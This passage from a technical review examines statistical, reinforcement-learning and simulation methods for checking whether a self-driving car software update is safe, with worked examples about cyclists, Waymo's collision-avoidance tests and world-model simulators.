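The method also requires a lot of driving once a death occurs. After one death, supporting a claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence takes about 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the rate is below the original goal, because the assessor stated no beliefs about rates that low.

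### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to updates. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as people. The developer replaces it with version B, and the assessor states how confident they are that B is no worse than A. The number of clean miles B needs before the assessor can make the same claim about it depends heavily on that confidence:

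| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 10 weeks |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 85 weeks |

In the last row, version B needs more driving than the 69 million miles version A needed starting from nothing, because the assessor had strong direct confidence in A's design but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. In the most pessimistic case that fits these beliefs, A is almost perfect and there is a 20% chance that B just fails to meet the limit. Clean miles by A cannot rule this out. Beyond a certain point, they even make it harder to show that B is safe, because they are stronger evidence that A was exceptionally good, which leaves more room for B to be worse.

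Assessing B from scratch would avoid this, but the assessor would then have to justify 90% confidence in the new design too, instead of copying the figure from the old one.

The calculation assumes that each version has a constant death rate and that the outcome of one mile doesn't affect the outcome of the next. Road conditions must also stay the same, or the assessor has to factor the change into their doubt. Most importantly, the assessor has to justify their stated confidence that B is no worse, because miles driven by the old version can't be used to test it.

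If the assessor is wrongly certain that B is no worse than A, the method adds A's death-free miles to B's record and approves B before it has driven at all. If B's true death rate were ten times the human rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have a death about every five weeks, while the calculation still gave 95% confidence that B was as safe as human drivers. If the assessor were 99% confident instead of certain, the method would first require 19 million miles without a death, which a version that bad would probably not complete.

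A figure like 99% is hard to justify. To support it with a record of past updates, a developer would need about 300 in a row that didn't raise the death rate. By the 3/n rule, that would show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of updates do. The developer would also have to know that none of the 300 had raised the rate, which can't be measured from the fleet's driving within a normal release cycle.

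Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced...*, examine the same kind of claim for safety-critical software in general. They note that regulators already accept such claims informally. French railway law, for example, requires safety after a change to be "at least equivalent" to safety before it.

The model counts failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a signal to shut down a reactor or, for a car, a cyclist swerving into the lane. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is about one in ten, because there is a 10% chance that it is worse, and in the worst case it would then fail on every demand.

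Testing quickly removes this extreme case. Littlewood and colleagues also consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system falls to 1.04 in 1,000. But more demands without a failure can never bring it below one in 1,000, the limit the assessor gave for the old system. To get below that, the assessor must assign some probability to the old system having no faults, which is hard to imagine for a driving policy.

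Littlewood and colleagues also warn that reusing beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when engineers are certain that the new system is no worse. The update may have turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one. Failure-free tests quickly rule out a very bad system, but a moderately bad one can pass many tests before it fails. In one of their examples, with 10,000 demands passed and complete certainty that the new system is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate is 1.4 per 10,000 demands, whereas reusing the old prior would give about 0.8.

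*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that applies these ideas to phased rollouts. The developer uses clean driving so far to predict the chance of clean driving over a limited period ahead, and expands the fleet in stages as the predictions improve. This seems better suited to updates than trying to prove a very low death rate in advance, although people still bear some of the risk while the evidence builds up.

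### Rules that accept a new policy only if the data support it

In reinforcement learning, software learns a policy by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Some researchers have added a safety check to this process. A new policy replaces the old one only if recorded data show, at a chosen level of confidence, that it performs well enough.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an early version of such a rule. The user picks a minimum performance, such as the old policy's average score, and an acceptable error probability, such as 5%. The algorithm guarantees that the probability of returning a policy below the minimum is no higher than the chosen error probability. If it can't find a policy that passes, it returns none and the old one stays in use.

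The algorithm uses a fifth of the recordings of the old policy to search for one promising candidate. It keeps the rest for a single test, because if it tested many candidates on the same data, one might pass by luck. To estimate how the candidate would have scored, the algorithm gives each recording a weight. A recording counts for more if the candidate would have been more likely than the old policy to choose the same actions, and for less if it would have been less likely. The algorithm then uses the weighted scores to calculate a lower confidence limit on the candidate's average score, and accepts the candidate only if this limit reaches the minimum.

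Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the limit. One relies on no additional assumptions but needs a lot of data. The other two, one based on a t-test and the other on repeated resampling, need less data but give only approximate guarantees.

The tests used a small grid that the software has to cross, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and a model of online advertising based on real company data. On the hill problem, the strictest version of the method found an improvement with 900 recorded runs, or 400 with a better search method. In tests with repeated updates, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time on the hill problem and never on the other two, well below the 5% allowed. These repeated tests reused old test data to save runs. Strictly speaking, this reuse breaks the guarantee after the first change of policy.

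None of the experiments involved driving on a road, where the weights can become extreme over a long drive. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of 100 recorded actions, that recording gets a weight of nearly 14,000, so a few drives can dominate the estimate. If the new policy takes actions the old one never would have, the recordings contain no information about those actions. The algorithm then tends to underestimate the new policy's performance, which is cautious but could block many good updates.

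The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it becomes approximate if traffic changes or the fleet moves to a new city. It applies to each update separately. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that over any number of updates, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy was at most twice the chosen error probability. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this limit to the number of updates times the error probability. At 5% per update, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, so the method guarantees nothing useful over a long series of releases.

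The biggest problem for road safety is that the guarantee covers only the average score. Suppose a drive scores 0 if it ends in a collision and 1 otherwise, and collisions happen on one drive in 100,000. If an update triples the collision rate, the average score falls only from 0.99999 to 0.99997. A few hundred or even a few thousand recordings would be too few to detect the difference.

Confidence-aware reinforcement learning, which Zhong Cao and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2021, uses a rule-based planner by default and lets the learned policy act only in situations where the data give enough confidence that it will do better. In principle this suits the cyclist problem, since the car could use the new behaviour on an open road and keep the old one next to parked cars. But the software has to distinguish these situations. If it groups all cyclists near parked cars together,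 thousands of recordings of cyclists who rode straight on could lead it to choose the new behaviour where the old one is safer.

### How the average can improve while one situation gets worse

The collision figures from the cyclist example show how a test of the average can approve a dangerous update.

| Collisions per 10 million miles | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind after needless braking | 9 | 4 |
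| Collision with a swerving cyclist | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

If each version drives 100 million miles and the counts match these rates, the old one has 100 collisions and the new one 70. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the versions were equally safe, so the new version would pass a statistical test for improvement. It does have fewer collisions in total, but it also hits 30 cyclists, compared with 10 for the old one.

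One option is to weight collisions by how much harm they do. If a rear-end collision counts as 1 and a collision with a cyclist counts as w, the old version scores 9 + w for its nine rear-end collisions and one cyclist collision, and the new version scores 4 + 3w for its four and three. The new version is better only if w is less than 2.5. Most people would probably consider hitting a cyclist more than 2.5 times as bad as a low-speed rear-end collision, so the update would fail. The result depends on a value judgement, which is easy to miss when it is built into an acceptance rule's reward function.

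Weighting still allows improvements in one kind of situation to offset harm in another. If the old version had 30 rear-end collisions and the new one had 4, the update would pass unless w was more than 13. A developer who wants to prevent this has to test each kind of situation separately. Even then, the developer can't prove that a rate has not risen at all, only that it has not risen by more than a chosen margin. Testing against such a margin is called non-inferiority testing, and Kalra and Paddock mention it as a possible way to reduce the miles needed for comparisons with human drivers.

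Testing each category separately brings back the shortage of miles, since the fleet has to drive far enough to test the rarest one. It also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 40 independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless update has about an 87% chance of failing at least one. To keep the overall rate near 5%, each test's false alarm rate has to be about 1 in 800. The number of events needed to notice a doubling then rises from about 8 to about 18 by the normal approximation used earlier, so the fleet has to drive more than twice as far.

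The records have to be detailed enough to separate the categories. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether a car should intervene, and compared logs that distinguish false alarms from missed dangers with logs that record only that a failure occurred. They found that assessors who tried to use the coarser logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In the cyclist example, a log that recorded both needless braking and missed cyclists as "failures" would show the total falling, but not that one kind of failure had tripled. A log that separated the two would still not single out cyclists who swerve around opening doors unless it also recorded the doors.

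## Testing an update in simulation

Simulation eases the shortage of test miles because a computer can run thousands of dangerous encounters overnight without endangering anyone. Engineers usually begin by running the release candidate on recordings of real drives. They then add simulated road users who respond to the car, run a library of difficult scenarios, and search for failures the library does not cover.

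### Replaying recorded drives

Open-loop testing is the simplest kind of replay. Engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new version and compare the path it plans with the path the car actually took. The new version never moves the car, so every plan starts from the recorded position and small mistakes cannot build up. The test can therefore miss failures like one reported in *RealEngine* (2025), where a research model called ST-P3 planned inconsistent paths from one moment to the next. When its plans controlled the simulated car, the errors accumulated until the car drove out of the valid area.

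In closed-loop replay, the new version drives the simulated car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This works as long as the car stays close to what it did in the recording. Suppose the old version drove at 12 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed, and the new version slows to 8. The recorded follower keeps going at 12 and hits the simulated car five seconds later, although a real driver would have slowed down.

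Replay can also hide a conflict. A pedestrian may have waited at the kerb because the old version drove past without slowing. If the new version slows, a real pedestrian might step out, but the recorded one stays at the kerb and the test shows no conflict. This error is worse for safety than a false collision because nothing alerts engineers to it.

Once the car leaves its recorded path, the recorded camera images no longer match its position, so the simulator has to generate new ones. Testers can mistake errors in these images for bad driving. *RECAST* (2026) compared two ways of drawing the other vehicles, using the same planner and background. The planner's no-collision rate was 22.2% with one and 63.0% with the other. A developer who changed the simulator and the driving software in the same month could easily credit an improvement to the wrong one.

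Replay is still valuable for comparing two versions of a policy because it is repeatable. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but deliberately tests against replayed traffic, because otherwise the score would depend partly on the model that controls the other cars. *DriveE2E* (2025) makes a similar choice, and lists as its main limitation that the other cars don't react. Replay is least reliable for the updates that change the car's behaviour most.

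### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new version runs in a vehicle on the road without controlling it. It receives live sensor data and works out what it would do, while the approved version or a human drives. Engineers then look at the moments where its choices differ from what the vehicle did.

Shadow testing exposes the new version to far more situations than a test with safety drivers, without letting it endanger anyone. In the cyclist example, a shadow version on every car would encounter all of the roughly four cyclists a week who swerve around an opening door. But the old version also brakes hard for no reason about 200 times a week, at the assumed rate of once per 10,000 miles, and the new version would usually disagree with it. Engineers would have to find four dangerous disagreements among roughly 200 harmless ones, and in all of them the new version would brake less, as the engineers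 wanted.

Shadow mode shares a weakness with replay, because other road users respond to whoever is driving, not to the new version. If the new version would have kept its speed near a cyclist, the test doesn't show how the cyclist would have responded. There seems to be little published evidence on how many faults developers catch with shadow mode.

### Simulated road users who react

A simulator can instead let other road users respond to the car. The widely used nuPlan benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), does this with the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules that makes each simulated car follow the centre of its lane and adjust its speed to the car ahead.

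The rules are too simple for much of city driving. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced them with a model trained on recorded traffic and tested the same planner in both kinds of simulated traffic. The planner's collision rate was 2.33% among the rule-based cars, 1.45% among the learned ones and 1.53% in plain replay. Peng and colleagues attribute the highest rate to the rule-based cars responding only to what is directly ahead of them, which makes them react late to a car coming from the side. Some of a candidate's collisions in rule-based traffic are therefore caused by the simulator.

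The kind of traffic can also change how well a planner appears to drive. In *CaRL* (2025), planners trained to imitate recorded driving scored 85 to 90 out of 100 in replayed traffic but had difficulty adapting to reactive traffic. A rule-based planner scored over 92 in both. Running the old and new versions in both kinds of traffic makes sense because a regression may show up in only one.

Neither setting would help much with the cyclist problem. nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because its developers considered their behaviour too uncooperative to model well. Learned models could in principle do better, but a model trained on recordings in which almost no cyclists swerve around doors is unlikely to produce many who do.

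### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account of a scenario library used for release decisions. It describes tests that Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo outlined the programme in 2020, and collision avoidance was still one of its twelve release criteria in 2025. However, the software and the simulator have both changed since 2022, and Waymo does not appear to have published newer results.

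Staff built a library of conflicts that other road users start. They systematically combined road layouts, road users and manoeuvres, dropped the combinations that could not occur in the service area, and checked the rest against crash databases and recorded near misses. They staged most scenarios on a test track, with mannequins where people would have been at risk, and used the sensor recordings to build simulations. They could then change the other road user's speed or position to make a scenario harder. They created scenarios entirely by computer when staging them was too dangerous or needed something a track lacked, such as a tram.

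The reference driver is NIEON, the attentive-driver model from Waymo's release criteria. Waymo fitted the model's response time to human data and uses a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. NIEON's result is the best of three simulated outcomes, from braking, swerving left and swerving right. This is a demanding standard because a human has to choose without knowing the outcomes. In simulations of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake.

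To pass, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injury events. It had to meet this standard in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, for all vehicles combined, and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined. Staff also checked that each group contained enough scenarios of medium difficulty, because fast and slow drivers would get the same score in a group with only easy or unavoidable conflicts.

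The library for the new cities had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met every criterion, but they do not give the scores, so readers cannot tell by how much it passed.

Kusano and colleagues are more open about the library's gaps. Staff reviewed 419 collisions that simulation predicted would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) calls this technique "what if" simulation. The library did not cover 106 of the collisions, or 25%. Nearly half of the missing events involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Staff added the missing scenarios. Kusano and colleagues take the result as a sign that the library covered most conflicts, which is true, but it missed a quarter of those found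 in road testing, so road testing is still badly needed to find the gaps.

When Waymo ran the same software through the tests about ten times, the collision score for a group usually varied by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios. The average group has about 370 scenarios, so 1.5% is five or six collisions. A single run might not show that an update adds two or three collisions.

In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The previous release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The new release still met the criterion, and staff made no further changes because they considered its behaviour more cautious. They may well have been right, since passing close to a pedestrian leaves little room for error. But the criterion compares the software with a model of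 a human, not with the previous release, so a regression can pass if the previous release had more than met the criterion.

The collision count also leaves out impacts to the rear of the car, although the injury measure includes them. In the cyclist example, being hit from behind less often would do little to improve the new version's results on this test.

### Searching for failures nobody has listed

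A fixed scenario library makes it easy to compare releases, but it contains only situations that someone has already found. Adaptive stress testing searches for new ones. An algorithm controls the car's surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements, and learns by trial and error how to make the car crash. It gets a higher reward for crashes that involve more likely movements, because otherwise it would find unrealistic failures, such as a pedestrian who darts back and forth until the car hits them.

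Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, write the reward at each step as

reward = λ log p(x | s) + (1 if the car fails, otherwise 0)

Here x is the disturbance the algorithm chooses, p(x | s) is how likely that disturbance is to occur naturally in situation s, and λ is a small positive constant. In the paper's driving example, a pedestrian has a 0.01 probability per step of accelerating in a given direction and a 0.96 probability of keeping a steady velocity. Over three steps, a crash that requires one sudden movement is about 9,000 times as likely as one that requires three, so the search favours it.

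This kind of search can show engineers how the car might crash, but not how often it will. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the crash rate faster. They trained simulated background vehicles to create danger at well-chosen moments. Most driving is uneventful and teaches these vehicles very little, so the researchers removed the uneventful stretches from the training data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives another driver running a red light as an example of what they kept.

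Simulated traffic that is made more dangerous than real traffic causes far more crashes, so the results need correcting. If the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as it is on real roads, each crash that follows should count as a thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues claim that their approach makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. They also tried it on test tracks, where a real car running the Autoware driving software drove among virtual traffic.

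At that rate, the 91 million miles needed to notice a doubling in collisions with swerving cyclists would fall to between 910 and 91,000 simulated miles. That would make a statistical test practical before every release. But the correction depends on knowing how common each manoeuvre really is. If engineers assume that cyclists swerve around doors a tenth as often as they actually do, the estimated collision rate will be a tenth of the true one, and more simulated driving will not fix the error.

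The search also must restart for each new version, unless engineers can reuse what they learned from the old one. Corso and Kochenderfer tested such reuse on a simulated car approaching a crossing pedestrian. The car had a blind spot that shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. Their method combined the search strategies from earlier versions with one that started from scratch, and learned which to rely on in each situation. In some cases this cut the training needed by more than a factor of ten. Simply adjusting the previous strategy often worked worse than starting from scratch.

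Reuse helped less when the versions failed in different ways. In a simpler grid game with such versions, the basic method took longer than a fresh search, although an extended method cut training by up to half in some cases. A new regression may likewise differ from the old version's failures. In the cyclist example, though, the old version already hit swerving cyclists occasionally, so searching that version could have shown engineers where to look.

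### Choosing which tests to repeat

A developer in a hurry to send out a hotfix may want to repeat only some of the tests. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called CRISP, in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*. The team includes engineers from General Motors.

Researchers simulated seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck, in 22 driving scenarios. They tested adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping. The 224 tests took 59 hours to run in Simulink, an engineering simulation program. The original software passed them all by staying at least 20 metres behind the car ahead or within one metre of the lane centre.

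For each test, CRISP records how close the old software came to breaking the rule and ranks the tests by this margin, smallest first. It also reduces the number of tests by comparing the margins of the seven vehicles in each scenario. If they differ by less than a chosen threshold, CRISP tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin and assumes that the other six would have the same result.

Bombarda and colleagues then made five updates that caused some of the tests to fail. The last column shows what CRISP missed at the highest threshold, where it runs one vehicle per scenario.

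| Update | Failing tests | Failing tests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control uses only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 15% |
| Cruise control keeps 10 metres' distance instead of 20 and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 4% |
| Lane keeping uses only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 18% |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 68% |
| Lane keeping receives a tenth of the true road curvature | 7 of 91 | 0% |

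On average, CRISP saved about 3.3 hours per update and found 78.8% of the failing tests. The 78.8% is a generous count because it includes failing tests that were never run but whose representative vehicle failed.

Bombarda and colleagues report time savings of only 26% to 30%. Running one vehicle out of seven should save about 86%, since they say that the tests take roughly equally long. The method may be faster than reported, or it may have run more tests than described.

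The ranking gave mixed results. CRISP needed three tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 5.3 in random order and 1.6 for AP-DISC, an existing method that looks for abrupt jumps in the software's output. CRISP was better on average at moving all the failing tests earlier in the order. But for the update that halved the following distance, it needed nine tests to find the first failure, compared with about three in random order.

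Although CRISP missed 21% of the failing tests, it found at least one failure for each of the five updates, and one failure is enough to stop a release. However, these updates were crude, and most broke dozens of tests. A subtler update might cause only one vehicle to fail in one scenario, and it would pass if CRISP ran a different vehicle in that scenario.

The missed failures also matter after engineers stop a release. Across the five updates, CRISP missed 31 of the 134 failing tests. Engineers who repair only the failures they know about may release a second version that still contains the others. They could avoid this by using the short test run to reject bad candidates quickly and running the full set before approving an update. Saving three hours does not seem worth the risk of approving an update on the short run alone, especially as ten computers could run all 224 tests in about six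 hours.

A more basic problem with ranking tests by the old version's margin is that an update can break tests the old version passed comfortably. In the cyclist example, the old version braked whenever a cyclist might swerve, so it would probably have passed many of the car-door tests by a wide margin. CRISP would put those tests near the end of the list, even though the update breaks them. Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when an update preserves the relationship between the old margins and the new behaviour, but engineers often don't know whether it does until they have run the tests.

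The study also provides little evidence about full self-driving. Cruise control and lane keeping are driver assistance functions, and a planner for city streets has to handle many more kinds of situation. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, also studied lane keeping and tried to predict, without running the tests, which ones would fail. Predictions were best when they combined the shape of the road with data on how the car drove. But the driving data become available only when a test runs, so engineers assessing a new version would have to use data from the old one.

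### Familiar routes and changed ones

A new version that passes all the old tests may still fail in situations they don't cover. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested for this problem with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator popular with researchers. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a standard CARLA situation and the other changed one thing about it, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

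All seven of the tested driving models that had learned from data successfully completed a smaller share of the changed routes than of the familiar ones, with an average relative drop of 22.8%. The share fell by only 1.8% for a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's information, which shows that the changed routes were drivable. The researchers had extended this program to handle the new situations, so it is not a fair comparison for the learned models.

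Models often drove into trucks or hay bales that blocked the whole road. Every model that the researchers examined closely went from a nearly perfect score to zero when a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. One of them, TransFuser++, has a laser sensor that should have detected the wall whatever was printed on it. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, scored 100 at roadworks but zero after the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. It seems to have learned to avoid rows of cones rather than obstacles in general.

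The models did better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar or ignore an object beside the road. Their combined score fell by an average of 7% when they had to slow down, and 54% when they needed new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road.

The comparison between two models is particularly relevant to updates:

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
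|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |

If a developer replaced TransFuser++ with SimLingo, measured performance would improve by a tiny amount on the familiar routes but drop by six percentage points on the changed routes. Running both versions on both kinds of route would reveal the drop.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads. The models are research systems, most of them trained on CARLA's limited set of objects, and a commercial fleet has far more varied data. Printed walls are rare, but blocked roads and roadworks with missing cones are not, so a developer would benefit from including small changes like these in its own tests.

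### What counts as a failure

A simulator needs a rule for deciding whether a test has passed, which software engineers call a test oracle. The simulator can report only violations of the rules it has been given, in the scenes it includes. The difficulty of writing good rules is called the oracle problem.

If the rule for failing a test is too narrow, bad driving can pass. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues counted a test as a failure when the car left its lane, so a car that braked violently for no reason but stayed in its lane would pass. In the cyclist example, a simulator that reports only collisions would not flag the new version for overtaking a cyclist at a distance of 30 centimetres, although a safety driver probably would.

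Rules can also penalise driving that is not obviously dangerous. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's recorded violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still stopped, but further back from the line than CARLA allows. An engineer who looked only at the violation totals might block a harmless update or spend weeks fixing the wrong thing.

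A better rule does not always solve the problem. The extra collisions in Waymo's pedestrian tests came from behaviour that its staff considered more cautious, and a strict ban on regressions would have blocked that behaviour. Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by flagging every scene in which the old and new versions behave differently, which requires no definition of good driving. Someone still has to decide which version drove better, and retraining a large network may produce thousands of scenes to review.

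## Methods for carrying results from simulation to the road

Engineers use the term "sim-to-real transfer" for two aims. One is to train a driving policy in simulation so that it drives well on real roads. The other is to design simulated tests so that a release candidate that passes in the simulator would also pass on real roads. A method can serve one aim and be useless for the other. For example, training a policy in exaggerated fog may well improve its driving in real fog, but its crash rate in the exaggerated fog is not an estimate of its crash rate on real roads.

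Checking an update depends mostly on the second aim. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of wrong verdict: false confidence, when a real failure does not appear in simulation, and false alarms, when a simulated failure would not happen on the road. The paper, which maps 235 studies, also separates "sim2real" methods, which make something from simulation usable in reality, from "real2sim" methods, which use real measurements to build or adjust the simulator. Many of the methods that help with test verdicts are real2sim.

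Updates to the driving policy make it harder to carry simulation results over to the road. Engineers build and check a simulator largely with data from vehicles running the old version, and the new version may take the car into situations those data do not cover.

### Calibrating the vehicle and its sensors

To calibrate a simulator, engineers give the real car and the simulated one the same commands and adjust the simulator until the two respond alike. They might record how quickly the car slows after a brake command and set the simulated brake delay and tyre grip to match. If the simulated brakes respond even 0.1 seconds too early, a real car travelling at 12 metres per second will stop 1.2 metres further on than the simulator predicts.

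The method assumes that settings fitted in one set of conditions still hold in others. In the cyclist example, the old version brakes early and often, while the new one brakes only once a cyclist swerves, and then probably harder. A brake model fitted to the old version's moderate stops may be wrong near the limit of the tires' grip. Engineers can correct the model fairly easily by doing hard stops on a test track, without waiting for the new version to need one.

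It is harder to avoid tuning the simulator to the old software. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) studied robot arms that pick up and place objects. They matched the simulated cameras, table and background to the real ones, then adjusted the lighting until the policy performed as well as possible in simulation. Simulated and real scores for one of their policies correlated fairly well (0.72). But a driving developer who tuned a simulator this way would fit it partly to the old version's quirks, and a retrained vision model may respond differently to the same lighting.

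### Randomising what engineers cannot measure

In domain randomisation, engineers randomly vary simulator settings, such as lighting, textures, tyre grip and sensor noise, from one run to the next while the policy trains, so that it cannot rely on any particular setting. They hope that the real world will then amount to one more variation, which requires real conditions to fall within the range they chose.

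Randomisation is mainly a training method, but it can also show how much a test result depends on an uncertain setting. Suppose engineers know only that the brake delay is between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. At 12 metres per second, stopping distance varies by 2.4 metres across that range. If the candidate avoids the cyclist at every delay in the range, engineers don't need the exact figure. If it fails above 0.25 seconds, they know to measure the delay next. The share of runs that fail depends on the range they chose, so it can't be read as a crash probability.

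Badithela and colleagues used a modest version of this in their tests. For each real starting position, they ran the simulated robot from 20 positions within a two-centimetre square and averaged the scores, because a single run can succeed or fail by luck.

Updating the driving policy affects randomisation less than calibration, because randomisation never depended on the simulator matching the real world exactly. However, varying how objects look does not add missing behaviour. If simulated cyclists do not swerve around a car door, changing the door's colour will not make them do so.

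### Adapting images and other inputs

Image translation uses a neural network to make simulated camera images look more like real ones while keeping the layout of the scene. It is one kind of domain adaptation, which also includes training a policy to respond the same way to simulated and real inputs, and gradually replacing the simulator's perfect information with information closer to what a real car has.

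*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) takes the gradual approach, training the policy first on a perfect overhead view supplied by the simulator and then on a degraded one. With one learning algorithm, the collision rate fell to between 0.31 and 0.48 after the switch, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 under the original training method. But the degraded view also made the policy drive far more cautiously and cover much shorter distances, so some of the improvement may have come from driving less. These figures come from training in simulation and do not show how a real car would perform.

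The main assumption in testing with translated images is that the translation preserves everything the driving software needs. A network that makes a simulated street look more realistic might also blur the edge of a half-open door. Whether that matters depends on the software version under test, because a retrained perception model may rely on details that the old one ignored. Engineers can check by giving the software a real image and its simulated counterpart and comparing the resulting plans. They need to repeat this check after every perception update, even if the translation network has not changed.

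### Rebuilding recorded scenes

In neural rendering, engineers fit a three-dimensional model to camera and lidar recordings of a real drive, using methods such as neural radiance fields or 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs. The simulator can then draw the scene from positions the original car never occupied, so the updated driving policy can drive through it.

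Simulated variants of real scenes can help with training as well as testing. *SimScale* (2025) describes training on variants in which the car drifts out of its lane or nearly hits something, each paired with a computed example of how to recover. A model trained on 120,000 samples with reactive traffic scored slightly higher on a driving benchmark than one trained on 141,000 samples with non-reactive traffic (44.4 compared with 43.7).

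Waabi, the self-driving truck developer, makes the boldest claim about how well rebuilt scenes predict real driving. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World. Staff recreate a real drive, run the same software release through it, and compare the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Comparing simulated and real drives individually is better than comparing totals. Urtasun points out that a simulator could produce the right amount of hard braking for the wrong reasons. For example, the simulated truck could brake for imaginary pedestrians while the real one brakes for scraps of tyre.

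The number is hard to interpret because Waabi measured it itself and does not give the number of tests in its post. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, an error of 0.3% over 300 metres is 0.9 metres, which is trivial on an empty freeway but could decide whether a car hits a cyclist. The post's five examples are lane changes and merges rather than emergencies, and their scores average 99.4%. The result is decent evidence that the simulator reproduces real driving for one software release in the situations Waabi tested, but it is not the "irrefutable evidence" Urtasun calls it. A later release would need its own comparisons.

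Like replay, rebuilt scenes are most reliable close to the recorded path. Waymo (2026) says that purely reconstructive methods suffer "visual breakdowns" when the simulated route differs too much from the original. Waymo was promoting its alternative, but the limitation is real because no model can recover the far side of a parked van from recordings that never showed it. An update that makes the car pass cyclists on a different line will move the simulated car towards these gaps in the recordings. Engineers can measure how far each simulated run strays from the recorded path and treat results from the distant runs with suspicion.

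### Learned world models as simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts what the car's sensors will show next, given what they have shown so far and what the car does. It does not need a recording of the place being simulated. It can alternate with the driving policy in closed-loop simulation, but this requires a lot of computation. With two graphics processors, the model in *ZYT-World* (2026) generates four frames a second for a set of seven cameras.

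Several developers now have such models. Wayve described one called GAIA-1 in 2023. Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, in February 2026. Waymo says that the model generates camera and lidar data, and that engineers can change the weather with a written prompt or create scenes the fleet has hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant. It calls the results "hyper-realistic" and says the model stays consistent on completely new routes, but the announcement contains no comparison of simulated and real drives. Xiaomi uses its model to test its own driving software, but the scores in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) measure the visual quality of the video.

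Visual quality is a poor guide. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested two open research models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 real clips and a manoeuvre to carry out, such as a turn, then used a separate network to identify what the car did in the generated video.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
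| Clips that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested period with average error within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

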